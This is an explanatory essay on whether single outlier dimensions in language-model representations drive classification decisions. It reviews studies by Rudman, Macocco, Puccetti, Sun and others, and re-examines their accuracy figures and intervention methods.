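# Whether one outlier dimension can drive a language model's decisions

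## Dimensions of a representation and what makes one an outlier

A language model that sorts film reviews turns each review into a list of numbers and then turns that list into a label. In BERT-base, which Google released in 2018, the list has 768 numbers, and a small final component, the classification head, computes "positive" or "negative" from them. At a few of the 768 positions, the values are much larger than elsewhere or vary much more from one text to the next. Researchers call these positions outlier dimensions. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) concluded that in some models the value at one such position drives the decision. Other researchers assign these positions quite different roles, and the disagreement matters to anyone trying to explain a model's decision from the numbers inside it.

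### From a review to a label

The model first cuts the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a series of layers (12 in BERT-base). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its result to the list it received, so the list keeps its length, and position 308 after the second layer is still position 308 after the tenth. The list for one token at one layer is called a representation, or hidden state, and each position in it is a dimension. A classifier usually represents the whole review with the last-layer representation of a single token. That token is a special marker at the start of the text in BERT and the final token in GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts the next word.

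Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large corpus to fill in hidden words or continue a text. Fine-tuning is further training on one task with labelled examples, such as the film-review sentences in SST-2, which people have marked as positive or negative. Fine-tuning trains the new head and normally adjusts the rest of the model too.

In its simplest form the head is a weighted sum:

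score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

The label is "positive" if the score is above zero. The x's are the numbers for this review; the w's and b stay the same for every review. How far a dimension can move the score depends on its weight and on how much its value varies. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures this spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. A dimension with a standard deviation of 60 and a weight of 0.01 typically shifts the score by 0.6, as much as a dimension with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.6. A dimension that equaled 500 for every review would be large but have no variance. It could not separate good reviews from bad ones, and in the head it would only add a constant to the score, as b does. A good part of the dispute over outliers comes from confusing a dimension's size with its spread.

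The head's weights define a direction, which is a weighted combination of dimensions. A single dimension is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. Most current research looks for meaning in directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that networks represent features of their input as directions. Film-review sentiment is one of its supporting examples. Days of the week are a counterexample, because some models arrange them in a circle. Researchers had tried individual units first, and they often found that one unit responds to several concepts with no apparent connection (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). So researchers would not usually expect a single dimension to hold a whole classification task.

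A weighted sum alone doesn't explain why any one of the 768 positions should stand out, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the score unchanged. Some other steps in the model do operate on positions individually, and LayerNorm is the most important one here.

### LayerNorm

LayerNorm, short for the method that *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced, rescales a representation by its own spread and then stretches and shifts each dimension by learned amounts. For a representation with m dimensions:

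μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m

σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₘ − μ)²) / m

yᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The model learns a scaling factor γᵢ and a bias βᵢ for each dimension. In this formula, σ² is the variance across the dimensions of one representation, whereas the variance of a dimension is measured across many texts.

A four-dimensional example shows how an extreme value affects LayerNorm's output. With every γ set to 1, every β set to 0 and ε ignored, LayerNorm turns the representation (1, −1, 2, −2) into (0.63, −0.63, 1.26, −1.26). If the last input is 100 instead, the result is (−0.57, −0.62, −0.55, 1.73). The first three inputs are the same in both cases, but in the second their outputs lie within 0.07 of one another. Editing the extreme value before LayerNorm therefore changes every other dimension of the output too. The learned weights can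 also make an ordinary value extreme. For example, a γ of 10 in the last position turns the −1.26 in the first result into −12.6.

Many newer models use a variant from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which doesn't subtract the mean. The variant still divides by the overall size of the representation, so the squeezing remains.

### Five criteria for an extreme value

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outliers in the learned weights of the LayerNorm that ends each BERT layer. They searched for positions where the weights γ and β were both unusual in layer after layer. In BERT-base they found two, 308 and 381, but they had to loosen the thresholds for two other models. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, point out that this definition is not entirely formal.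 They added the condition that disabling the dimension must reduce performance unusually sharply on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Rudman and colleagues instead measured variance in the representations of fine-tuned models, and they call the dimension with the highest variance the principal outlier dimension. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ran 50,000 text fragments through larger models, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), and looked for dimensions that are extreme on at least half of the fragments. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied individual enormous values, which they named massive activations. These values appear in fixed dimensions but only at a few tokens.

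| Study | What the criterion applies to | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | A dimension's LayerNorm weights | γ and β both at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, in at least half of the layers |
| Puccetti and colleagues | The same weights, plus accuracy after disabling them | As above, and at least 5 times the damage on MNLI |
| Rudman and colleagues | A dimension's variance across texts | At least 5 times the average variance |
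| Macocco and colleagues | A dimension's values across texts, in the last layer | Median value within the top 1% of all absolute values in the layer |
| Sun and colleagues (2024) | One value at one token | Above 100 in magnitude, and about 1,000 times the median or more |

These criteria often share a name but select different dimensions. Rudman and colleagues present their definition as following the two earlier studies, but neither of those used variance across texts. Under their definition, Rudman and colleagues counted 62 outliers in BERT across all their tasks and training runs, while Kovaleva and colleagues found two in BERT-base. A dimension that held a large constant value would meet Macocco and colleagues' criterion but fail the variance test. If it instead stayed near zero on most texts and was very large on the rest, it would pass the variance test but not meet their criterion.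 Macocco and colleagues also found that most of their last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so a definition that requires a dimension to be an outlier in half the layers would exclude them.

Massive activations are the most extreme outliers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Sun and colleagues (2024) found at most four of them among about 40,000 values, in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was around 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. The team also searched two Llama 2 models for outlier dimensions under an older criterion, which required values above 6.0 in many layers and at many tokens. They found 10 in one model and 25 in the other, and none of these dimensions contained massive activations.

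Recent work confirms the pattern in newer models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the affected tokens as the first token and others with little meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the values through Llama 3 and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They found that one or two early blocks add the values and blocks near the end cancel them. A classification head that takes the last layer's output would therefore not receive them directly.

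Puccetti and colleagues also require that disabling a dimension harm performance before they count it as an outlier. They added this condition because not every dimension with extreme weights does harm when disabled, and they wanted to study the ones that do. The definition suits that purpose, but it can't be used to discover whether outliers matter, because it excludes harmless dimensions from the start. Which dimensions qualify also depends on the chosen task. MNLI doesn't apply to an image model, so for that model they had to use accuracy on an image-classification test instead. A study of whether outliers matter has to select them by size or spread alone.

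### How far one dimension dominates

An outlier dimension can account for only a small share of the total variance. In a representation with 768 dimensions, one with five times the average variance accounts for just 0.65%. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined eight recent open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, running 100 prompts through each and calculating how much of the variance across tokens fell on each dimension. The dimension with the most variance accounted for about 9% on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across the models. The top five together accounted for about 19%, ranging from 4% to 31%.

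In a model with 4,000 dimensions, an equal share of the variance would be 0.025% per dimension, so a dimension with 9% has about 360 times the average. The other dimensions still account for 91% of the variance. These figures describe general-purpose models, and fine-tuning on a single task may concentrate the variance further or spread it out.

How much one direction dominates also depends on the layer. In the middle layers of all eight models, Chakraborty and colleagues found nearly all the variance along one direction. A few massive activations at the first token would be enough to produce that. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) also describes a single outlier dimension dominating a representation, but there dominance refers to the first token's own values rather than to variance across texts.

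### Carrying information and relying on it

Suppose a loan officer decides on applications from a file that lists income, debts and postcode. An observer who sees only the postcodes can guess nine out of ten decisions correctly, because richer applicants cluster in certain districts. The officer may still not rely on the postcode. The observer can test this by resubmitting files with only the postcode swapped for another applicant's. If the decisions never change, the officer was relying on something else, probably income, and "refused because of the postcode" is a believable but false explanation. Erasing the postcode is a worse test, because the officer might return the file as incomplete, which would change the outcome without showing that a postcode had ever affected a decision.

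The same terms apply to a model. A dimension carries information about a property if you can predict the property from the dimension's value. Researchers usually check this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the representations. A threshold on one number is about the simplest probe there is. The model relies on the dimension if changing the value changes the output in the relevant way, which for a film review means from "positive" towards "negative" or back. Garbled output, or a drop to guessing, would be like the returned file.

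A good probe result does not establish that a model relies on the information the probe recovers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) states this explicitly, and Barez and colleagues treat probes as evidence about mechanism only when an intervention supports them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also reports that part of a model can influence the output even when a probe recovers little from it.

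An explanation of a decision is faithful if it names what the model computed with. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so someone can always find an input on which the two disagree. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. For example, they suggest that a method might be unfaithful for question answering but faithful for film-review sentiment. Similarly, "the outlier dimension decided it" could be a fair explanation for one fine-tuned model but a poor one for another.

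### Four views

Rudman and colleagues argue that in some fine-tuned models a single outlier dimension contains the answer to the task and drives the output. Macocco and colleagues and Puccetti and colleagues, in different ways, see outlier dimensions as specialised parts of the model with a lasting role related to word frequency. Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that the largest values hardly change with the input and act as constants that the model needs. Timkey and van Schijndel, whom Rudman and colleagues cite as opponents, argue that dominant dimensions contribute little to decisions and mainly distort researchers' measurements of representations.

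More than one of these can be true of the same model. A constant value at the first token of a middle layer is different from a widely varying value in the last layer, so evidence about one does not establish anything about the other.

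## The view that one outlier dimension holds the answer

Kovaleva et al. and Puccetti et al. found that disabling a few outlier dimensions badly damages BERT and similar models. Other researchers still regarded outliers as a defect of representations. Rudman et al. proposed that disabling outliers does damage because a model stores task knowledge in them. If so, the value in one outlier dimension should be enough to do the task almost as well as the whole model.

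### Eight models and five tasks

Four of the eight models in the experiment process a whole text at once: BERT, RoBERTa (BERT's design with longer training), ALBERT (a compact version that uses the same weights in every layer) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT). The other four process text from left to right and predict the next word: GPT-2 and the 70, 160 and 410 million parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open research models.

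The tasks come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark assembled from nine English-language datasets. Rudman and colleagues chose five tasks with two possible answers. They measured accuracy on GLUE's validation examples, which are held out of training, because the official test labels are private. The validation sizes below are from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), a thesis that used the same benchmark.

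| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 872 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence from Wikipedia contain the answer to a question? | 105,000 | 5,463 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 40,430 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from news stories mean the same? | 3,700 | 408 |
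| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 277 |

The team fine-tuned every model on every task four times, each time with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. This produced 20 fine-tuned versions of each model. The scores are averages over the four seeds.

### The one-number rule

The team ran 500 training sentences through a fine-tuned model to find the principal outlier dimension, the one that varied most, and its mean, μ. The rule then compares the value x for a new sentence with a threshold near the mean:

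label = 1 if x > μ + ε, otherwise label = 0

To set the offset ε, they tried every value from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the training data. If the rule was wrong more often than right, they reversed the inequality. They then applied the rule to the validation examples.

Suppose eight training reviews have these invented values in the principal outlier dimension: 172, 158, 149 and 121 for the four positive reviews, and 118, 70, 52 and 40 for the four negative ones. The mean is 110. With an offset of 0, the rule labels the review at 118 as positive and gets seven of the eight right. An offset of 10 raises the threshold to 120, and the rule gets all eight right. It then labels a new review at 131 as positive and one at 97 as negative, whatever the other 767 numbers are. If the positive reviews had the low values instead, the same threshold would get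 all eight wrong, and reversing the inequality would fix this.

The rule has very little room to fit the data by luck, so a high score is hard to dismiss as an accident. It has only 402 possible settings (201 offsets in each of two directions), while a classification head on 768 dimensions has 769 adjustable numbers. More importantly, the team chose the dimension by its variance alone and did not look at the labels until they set the threshold, so they could not have picked it because it happened to separate the two classes.

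The same grid of offsets suits some models better than others. In GPT-2, the principal outlier has a standard deviation of about 59 after fine-tuning (an average variance of about 3,512), so the grid doesn't reach one standard deviation from the mean. In BERT, the standard deviation is 2.2 (a variance of 4.87), so an offset of 50 would put every text on the same side of the threshold and give them all the same answer.

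### Where the rule works and where it fails

The table gives four individual results and then each model's average over the five tasks, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | Whole model | Principal outlier only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 91.77 | 91.69 |
| Pythia-410M, QNLI | 91.41 | 91.41 |
| BERT, QNLI | 90.11 | 69.69 |
| Pythia-410M, RTE | 71.88 | 47.66 |
| GPT-2, average | 81.90 | 79.66 |
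| ALBERT, average | 85.38 | 80.13 |
| Pythia-160M, average | 80.06 | 74.71 |
| Pythia-410M, average | 84.69 | 75.02 |
| BERT, average | 83.58 | 69.43 |
| RoBERTa, average | 88.17 | 71.21 |
| Pythia-70M, average | 76.23 | 65.84 |
| DistilBERT, average | 80.48 | 63.94 |

GPT-2 is the best evidence for the view. Discarding 767 of its 768 numbers lowers its accuracy on SST-2, a film-review task, by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it loses less than five points on every task. Rudman and colleagues also count ALBERT and the two larger Pythia models as successes. They count the remaining four models as failures, some of them severe. On SST-2, RoBERTa falls from 94.35 to 63.85, and DistilBERT falls from 90.14 to 54.39, little better than chance.

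The perfect tie for Pythia-410M on QNLI is compatible with a small real loss in accuracy. Every score listed for that model is a multiple of 1/128 (91.41% is 117 out of 128), which suggests that each was measured on only 128 answers. With so few, chance can easily move an accuracy near 90% by two or three points. But sampling error of that size can't explain the 24-point gap on RTE.

### The same scores measured against guessing

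Rudman and colleagues report each comparison as a percent drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the whole model's accuracy. On MRPC, GPT-2 scores 78.92 and its principal outlier dimension alone scores 74.08, a drop of 6.13%. This figure can give the impression that the single dimension kept about 94% of what the model had learned.

But 68.38% of the MRPC validation pairs do mean the same. Someone who answered "same" every time, without reading a word, would score 68.38. On the percent-drop scale this person would show a loss of only 13%. A fairer measure is the share of the gain over guessing that survives:

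(one dimension − guessing) / (whole model − guessing)

For GPT-2 on MRPC, this is (74.08 − 68.38) / (78.92 − 68.38) = 5.70 / 10.54, or 54%. The single dimension keeps about half of the model's gain over guessing.

*Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* reports the share of examples in each class for the other tasks, which allows the same calculation for them. The next table covers the four models in which the rule is supposed to work.

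| Task | Score from guessing | GPT-2 | ALBERT | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9 | almost 100% | 82% | 93% | 95% |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 95% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| QQP | 63.2 | 91% | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| RTE | 52.7 | 79% | 74% | none | none |
| MRPC | 68.4 | 54% | 61% | none | none |

"None" means that the rule scored below guessing. (For Pythia-410M the guessing score is approximate, since the sentences behind its results may have had a somewhat different mix of answers.)

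After the correction, the main finding still holds on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, where the principal outlier keeps at least three quarters of the gain in all four models, and usually more than 85%. The result is much weaker on RTE and MRPC, the two tasks with only a few thousand training examples, and it disappears there in both Pythia models. Fine-tuning may need more data than that to concentrate the answer in one dimension, but this is a guess, because the team did not vary the amount of data within a task.

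Failures also look worse on this scale. BERT's 22.66% drop on QNLI is a loss of just over half of its gain over guessing. Averaged over the five tasks, GPT-2's principal outlier keeps 91% of the gain and ALBERT's keeps 81%, while those of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Pythia-70M keep between 29% and 46%.

Rudman and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M barely beat always guessing the larger class on MRPC, and that no dimension of Pythia-70M beats it at all. Wang and colleagues had recommended F1 as a second measure for MRPC and QQP because their classes are uneven. F1 combines the share of pairs labeled as paraphrases that really are paraphrases with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. Rudman and colleagues report only accuracy.

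### Trying every dimension in turn

The team then applied the same rule to each dimension separately, whatever its variance. Other dimensions did much better in the models where the principal outlier had failed. In BERT on QNLI, the best single dimension, which has the fifth-highest variance, reaches 89.66, compared with 69.69 for the principal outlier and 90.11 for the whole model. On SST-2, the best dimension scores 93.26 in RoBERTa and 89.42 in DistilBERT, where the principal outliers scored 63.85 and 54.39. Averaged over the tasks, the best dimension loses about 5% or less of the whole model's accuracy in every model except Pythia-70M.

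A single dimension can therefore come close to the whole model's accuracy much more often than the first experiment suggested. But the second experiment makes it harder to say that this dimension is the principal outlier. The team chose the principal outlier in advance but found the best dimension by scoring all 768 against the labels, so some of the best dimension's advantage may be luck.

Accuracy tends to rise with variance. Rudman and colleagues report a strong correlation for nearly every model and task, with exceptions on RTE and MRPC. In GPT-2 the best dimension is always at or above the 99th percentile of variance, and in BERT it averages the 97th. In Pythia-70M it averages only the 58th, so the best dimension is often an ordinary one. The correlation alone doesn't show that outliers are special, because a dimension that varies more might separate the classes better for several reasons.

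The rule tests thresholds at fixed steps of 0.5 from the mean, which gives dimensions with a larger spread more useful thresholds. If a dimension has a standard deviation of 0.2, the thresholds nearest the mean are two and a half standard deviations away, so only the mean itself is useful. A dimension with a standard deviation of 5 gets about twenty useful thresholds. This may matter little on a balanced task like SST-2, where the mean is often a good place to divide the classes. On QQP, where 63% of pairs belong to one class, the mean could be far from the best threshold. Scaling the steps to each dimension's standard deviation would have given all dimensions a similar number of useful thresholds.

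In seven cases, the best single dimension scored higher than the whole model. The paper calls this surprising, and if the differences are real, the classification head lowered its score by using the other dimensions. Five of the seven cases are on RTE, which has 277 validation examples. Four of those five gains are smaller than one percentage point, or fewer than three examples, and the fifth, RoBERTa's, is about three points. The other two cases are both Pythia-410M. If its scores do rest on 128 answers, it gained three correct answers on QNLI and five on QQP.

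Another reason to ignore small differences here is that the reported scores are inconsistent. In GPT-2 on SST-2, the best dimension scores 91.43 and the principal outlier scores 91.69, but the best dimension can't score lower than any other. The team must have selected or evaluated the dimensions differently for the two sets of results. The discrepancy of a quarter of a point hardly affects the main comparison, but it is as large as some of the margins at issue.

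### Outliers before and after fine-tuning

To find out where the useful dimensions come from, Rudman and colleagues also counted the dimensions that met their variance criterion in each model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-2 had six before and eight after, and the three with the highest variance stayed the same. The variance of its principal outlier rose from about 619 to 3,512. They infer that fine-tuning adapts a few dimensions that already stood out after pre-training, rather than building a new store of information for each task.

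BERT's count of outlier dimensions went from 2 to 62, but the later figure combines all 20 fine-tuned versions, so any single version may have had far fewer. The four most common outliers in BERT are also the four most common in DistilBERT, so they seem to have persisted when DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT. In both GPT-2 and RoBERTa, at least one dimension was an outlier in every task and with every seed.

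The paper states that outlier dimensions persist through fine-tuning in all models, but the Pythia figures do not support that. Pythia-160M had 35 outliers before fine-tuning and 27 different ones across all its fine-tuned versions, so at least eight of the original 35 were not outliers in any fine-tuned version. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, no dimension was an outlier in more than 70% of the runs. Fine-tuning also reduced the variance of the principal outlier in the two larger Pythia models, from 32.71 to 9.85 in Pythia-160M and from 12.15 to 6.48 in Pythia-410M. The rule still works well on three tasks in both models, so a single dimension can separate the classes even when fine-tuning has not increased its variance.

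A companion study tried to influence the spread directly. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks and added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = task error + λ · (1 − I)

The score I is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and close to 0 when nearly all of it lies along one direction. A positive λ pushes the model towards even representations and a negative λ towards uneven ones. The researchers tried three positive and three negative values, and a negative one worked best in all 27 combinations of model and task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the task score in 21 combinations, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one.

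The gains were small, at most 1.2 percentage points, and many were no bigger than the variation between seeds. The modified method also had more settings to choose from than ordinary fine-tuning, which gives it a slight advantage. Still, negative values consistently worked better, which is good evidence that uneven variance does no harm in these models and may help a little. Rudman and colleagues cite the study in support of their view, but it is only indirect evidence, because the score I concerns directions rather than single dimensions and the added term acted on all layers at once. A model could benefit from uneven variance without keeping its answer in an outlier dimension.

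### From completing the task to driving the decision

Rudman and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the value in a single outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions." This is a stronger claim than the finding that the task can be completed from that value, and they do not explain how the finding supports it.

This view is plausible. A dimension that varies sixty times as much as its neighbours can move the classification head's score as far as they do with a sixtieth of the weight. If that dimension also separates the classes almost perfectly, training could reduce errors quickly by relying on it. A head that ignored it would have to combine many weaker dimensions to get the same answer. The view would also explain why earlier researchers saw damage when they disabled outlier dimensions.

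Each part of this argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Rudman and colleagues do not report the head's weights, so the principal outlier's contribution to the score is unknown. They also applied the rule only to fine-tuned models. Running it on the same models before fine-tuning would have shown how much of the answer was already readable from the outlier and how much fine-tuning added.

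The comparison also uses the correct labels rather than the model's own answers. On SST-2, GPT-2 is wrong on 8.23% of reviews and the rule on 8.31%. The published accuracies allow the two to disagree on less than 1% of reviews, if they are wrong on the same ones, or on as many as 16.5%, if their errors don't overlap. The higher figure would weaken a claim about what drives the model's decisions. For BERT on QNLI, the accuracies differ so much that the rule and the model must disagree on at least 20% of the examples.

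Above all, the team read the principal outlier but never changed it. They are like the observer who predicts the loan officer's decisions from postcodes. To test whether GPT-2 relies on the dimension, someone would have to replace its value for a positive review with the value from a negative one and see whether the label changes. Macocco and colleagues did set outlier dimensions to zero, but in pre-trained models that predict the next word, not in models with a fine-tuned classifier.

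Rudman and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for generalising about language models from BERT or RoBERTa alone, and they warn against doing the same with their own results. Their largest model has 410 million parameters, and they did not study the effect of size. They expect outliers to keep a role in larger models, because outliers persist in GPT-2 and most of the largest language models are also left-to-right. All five of their tasks have two possible answers, which suits a single threshold. A task with three classes would need at least two thresholds on the same dimension, and writing a paragraph involves choosing among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

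They also don't explain why the principal outlier works in some models and not in others. The left-to-right design can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-70M has that design and fails, and the outlier works in ALBERT, which doesn't have it. Size doesn't predict where the outlier works either. ALBERT is smaller than BERT, and Pythia-410M, the largest of the eight models, does worse than guessing on two of the five tasks.

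## The view that outlier dimensions are specialised parts of the model

Rudman and colleagues studied fine-tuned models and looked in their outlier dimensions for the answer to a single task. Other researchers argue that outlier dimensions already have an identifiable function in pre-trained models. Macocco and colleagues conclude that this function is to favour common words. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, conclude that some of the largest dimensions reflect the subject of a text, such as biology or mathematics. A dimension could have a lasting function of this kind without driving the model's decisions, because it could do the same thing for every text.

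### How the last layer scores each word

A model that predicts the next word ends with a large table of learned numbers called the unembedding matrix. It has one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every dimension. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the last-layer representation by the matching number in the token's row and adds up the products:

score of token t = c₁uₜ₁ + c₂uₜ₂ + … + cₙuₜₙ

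The c's come from the representation and the u's from the row for token t. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in a classification head, but with tens of thousands of possible answers. Because it is a sum, it splits exactly into two parts:

score of token t = (terms from outlier dimensions) + (terms from all other dimensions)

Suppose a model has two outlier dimensions, with the values 20 and −15 in some context. The row for "the" has 0.2 and −0.1 in those positions, and the row for "States" has 0.05 and −0.02. The outliers then add 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 to the score of "the" and 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to the score of "States". If the other dimensions add 3 to "the" and 12 to "States", the totals are 8.5 and 13.3. The model predicts "States", although the outliers add more to the score of "the".

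After computing the scores, the model only converts them into probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged. Setting a last-layer outlier to zero therefore removes only its own term from each score. The same edit in an earlier layer would pass through LayerNorm and the later blocks, and could change every other dimension.

### Outliers that favour common words

Macocco and colleagues took their 50,000 text fragments from Wikipedia articles. Each model read 100 words and predicted the start of the next one. The eight models have between 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions in the last layer, of which 4 to 38 met the criterion for an outlier. The team measured accuracy with the outliers set to zero, and then with all the other dimensions set to zero.

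| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, whole model (%) | Without outliers (%) | Only outliers (%) | Different tokens predicted, whole model | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
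| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so in six of the models the outliers clearly matter. In the first five rows, the outliers also all seem to favour common tokens. Without its 36 outliers, Pythia-12B spreads its predictions over about 3,600 more tokens and chooses common words less often. With only the outliers, it predicts "the" for 15,272 of the fragments and "a" for 5,015. Llama's outliers favour "in" and the comma, and OLMo's favour "the".

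The 36 dimensions reach an accuracy of 4.7%, and a fixed guess does nearly as well. "The" and "a" together are the right answer for 7.5% of the fragments, so a program that always gave the more common of the two would be right at least 3.75% of the time. The 36 dimensions therefore retain hardly anything that depends on the text. By contrast, Rudman and colleagues found that one dimension of GPT-2 was enough to match the whole model almost exactly on film reviews.

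### How a less common word wins

If the outliers favour common words and are large in most contexts, the model needs some way to predict rarer words. Macocco and colleagues considered whether the outliers reverse their effect and count against common words when a rarer word should come next, or whether they keep favouring common words but are outweighed by the other dimensions.

To find out, the team picked words that a model predicted equally often with and without its outliers. One of these words for Pythia-12B was "States". They then split the scores in every context where Pythia predicted it. The outliers still added about 5 to the score of "the", as much as they do when "the" is the prediction, and added only a little to "States". The model chose "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions favoured it by more. The five models in the first rows of the table all follow this pattern. (In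 OLMo the outliers lower both scores, but they lower the common word's score less.)

An extra 5 points multiplies a word's odds against a rival by about 150, which is a large effect, but the boost is nearly the same every time. Macocco and colleagues compare it to a constant term, and describe the outliers as favouring common words by default, which the rest of the model has to correct. The outliers are therefore a poor candidate for what drives a particular decision, even though they contribute to every one. If they add the same 5 points to "the" in both contexts, they can't explain why the model wrote "the" in one and "States" in the other.

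Some of the drop from 43.0% to 34.3% may come from losing the near-constant push. During training, the other dimensions learned to compensate for the outliers, so removing the outliers makes the model too likely to predict rare words. Macocco and colleagues set the outliers to zero. Replacing each outlier with its average value would have kept the constant push and removed only what varies with the text. They did find that the values of many individual outliers correlate with how common the predicted word is, so the outliers are not perfectly constant.

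Saved copies of Pythia-12B from different points in its training show that the model favours common words before most of its outliers appear. At step 500 it has a single outlier, and removing it has no effect on accuracy. Yet the model already overuses words such as "the", "that" and "and", and predicts only 667 different tokens. By step 4,000 it has 38 outliers, but removing them lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drop grows to 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. Macocco and colleagues infer that the model first learns to favour common words by other means and later uses the outliers for this, which frees the other dimensions to deal with context. Only 11 of the 38 outliers at step 4,000 are among the final 36, so the set of outlier dimensions was still changing.

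### Large outliers that hardly matter

OPT-13B and Gemma-9B have outliers too, but lose less than half a point without them. In both models, the outliers' contributions to a word's score roughly cancel out. These two models also have the most extreme outliers of the eight, averaging 29 standard deviations from the mean in OPT and 17 in Gemma, compared with 9 to 12 in the others. A dimension's extremeness is therefore a poor predictor of how much the model's output depends on it.

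Stable-12B is a different kind of exception. Removing its outliers lowers its score by 19 points, the largest drop in the table, but the model then predicts far fewer different tokens rather than more, and the outliers on their own don't favour any particular word. They must be doing something important other than promoting common words, but Macocco and colleagues leave open what it is. Their account fits five of the eight models, and they accept that a model can do without the kind of outliers it describes.

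### The opposite result in BERT

Puccetti and colleagues had already connected outliers with word frequency, but in their experiments removing them had the reverse effect. They set BERT's dimensions 308 and 381 to zero in every layer and had the model fill in hidden words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. Without the two outliers, BERT predicted common words more often and rare words less often.

They also found that both dimensions tend to have larger values for tokens that were common in the training text. The correlation is strongest in the middle layers for dimension 381 and in the early layers for dimension 308. It reaches about 0.5, but only 0.3 after fine-tuning on MNLI. Tokens with large values in these dimensions also receive attention from most other tokens in the sentence. In an example they plotted, this pattern disappeared when they removed the outliers. They suggest that BERT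 can then no longer attend to the special markers at the start and end of a text, which would explain why fine-tuned versions do so much worse without the outliers. On MNLI, removing both dimensions lowers accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random ones has no effect.

Macocco and colleagues offer two reasons for the conflict: BERT is a different type of model from the left-to-right ones they studied, and the two teams selected outliers by different criteria. It probably matters more that the teams intervened in different places. Macocco and colleagues changed the last layer, where an outlier can only add to or subtract from the scores. Puccetti and colleagues changed all 12 layers, which disrupted attention and everything that depends on it. A model that can no longer use the sentence well may predict common words regardless of what the removed dimensions did. If so, the result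 doesn't show that BERT's outliers make common words less likely. The two teams also measured the frequency of different words, one using the words the model reads and the other using the words it predicts.

To test whether word frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three small BERT models from the same starting point. For one model, they replaced many common tokens in the training text with random rare ones. Removing the worst outlier from that model lowered its MNLI score by 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 and 31.8 points for the other two. This supports their explanation, though they point out that the altered text also made the model worse overall, which could have reduced the effect of its outliers. They found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and attribute this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they did find outliers in an image model,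 which has no words, so word frequency can't be the only cause.

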